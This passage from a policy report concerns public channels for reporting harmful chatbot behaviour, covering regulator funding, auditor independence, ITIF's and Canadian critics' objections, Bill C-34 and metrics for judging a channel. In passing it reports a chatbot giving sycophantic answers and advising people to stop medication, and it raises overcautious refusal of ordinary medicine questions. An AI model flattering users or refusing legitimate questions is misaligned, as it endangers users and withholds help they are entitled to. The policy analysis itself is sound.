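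The alternative is to charge the companies. A fee of one cent a year per monthly user would raise $5 million from a service with 500 million users. The law should set the fee, because an organization that had to negotiate its budget with developers every year might hesitate to embarrass them.

The U.S. Senate bill shows how easily rules on auditor independence can go wrong. It requires each company to pay for an annual audit, but bars auditors from receiving money from any chatbot company during the audit or in the three years before it. Read literally, these rules prevent a company from paying its own auditor. Lawmakers could fix this by having companies pay the FTC, which would then hire the auditors.

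### Whether anyone can define chatbot harm

Some critics doubt that lawmakers can define the harm they want to prevent. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank often skeptical of technology regulation, argues that harm is subjective and that a vague duty to prevent it invites censorship and frivolous lawsuits. Companies might respond by blocking useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. ITIF also objects that many bills treat a shop's customer service bot like an artificial companion.

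Although ITIF objects to broad legal duties, it accepts that recent suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and it supports crisis referrals and a yearly count of them. Its criticism is strong where a company could face a penalty for failing to prevent undefined "emotional harm."

The objection applies less to a reporting channel. An agency needs a precise definition to punish a company, but not to receive an account of what happened. The form should separate what the chatbot wrote, such as advice to stop a medicine, from what happened to the person afterward, such as a hospital stay. Staff can then count both without deciding in each case whether one caused the other. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence yet of general causal links between design features and emotional harm, and recording these facts separately would help researchers look for such links. The form should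 also accept complaints that a chatbot refused to help, so that staff can detect the overcorrection that ITIF fears.

### What Canadian authors mean by reporting

In Canada, the debate about reporting has mostly been about whether AI companies should report their users to the police, rather than how people can report harmful AI behavior. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged ChatGPT conversations by the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. After this became public, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) warned ministers against a "reporting-first approach", meaning a law requiring companies to report their users' conversations to the police.

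Owen and Hayes object that mandatory police reports would require large-scale surveillance of private conversations and would come into play only once harm was imminent. This warning does not apply to users who report a chatbot. Owen and Hayes want a regulator that can examine companies' product designs and their decisions about when to alert the police. Complaints from the public could help such a regulator.

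Geist (2026) also opposes part of that remedy. He argues that extending Canada's proposed online harms law to chatbots would lead to monitoring of private conversations, because a company could hardly identify dangerous behavior without analyzing what people write. A user who volunteers one conversation doesn't raise this concern, but an investigator who asks a company to search everyone's logs for similar cases does. The investigator can reduce the intrusion by asking only for the number of matches, though software would still have to scan the conversations.

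The government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill covers chatbots and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). The commission would both run a complaints process for users and have the power to investigate companies and order corrections, as Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* explains. DLA Piper (2026) expects the changes to be several years away even if Parliament passes the bill quickly.

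### Measures that would show a channel works

The number of reports a channel receives is a poor measure of its value. Four other measures would be more informative, although an operator or a developer could distort each of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Reports that received a specific reply within 30 days, divided by all reports | Form letters |
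| Time to action | Days from receipt to the first test, log request or correction | Leaving out reports that are still waiting |
| Defects found first by users | Confirmed defects that a user reported before the developer's first internal record of them | Missing or late internal records |
| Repairs confirmed | Confirmed defects that an outside tester found repaired, divided by all confirmed defects | Tests that the developer has already seen |

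The operator should publish its median time to action and the time within which it acted on nine in ten urgent reports. The median can be four days even if a suicidal user's family waited three months for the operator to act.

Counting the defects that users find before the developer does requires the developer's cooperation or a legal demand. OpenAI's staff had noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update before its release, so no user could have reported it first. A user might still have been the first to report that ChatGPT was telling people to stop taking their medication. Checking this would require comparing the date of the earliest complaint with OpenAI's internal records.

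A repair should count only if it lasts. The tester who kept 200 tests secret could run them on the corrected version and again on the next model, because further training can bring an old flaw back. She should also check that the chatbot still answers ordinary questions about medicines, since a model that refuses all such questions would pass every test.

JCOTS suggests that Virginia review the quality of its reports after one year. If by then a channel had replied to nearly everyone who filed a report but had found no defect before the developers did, lawmakers could reasonably keep funding the replies and spend the rest of the money on independent testing.
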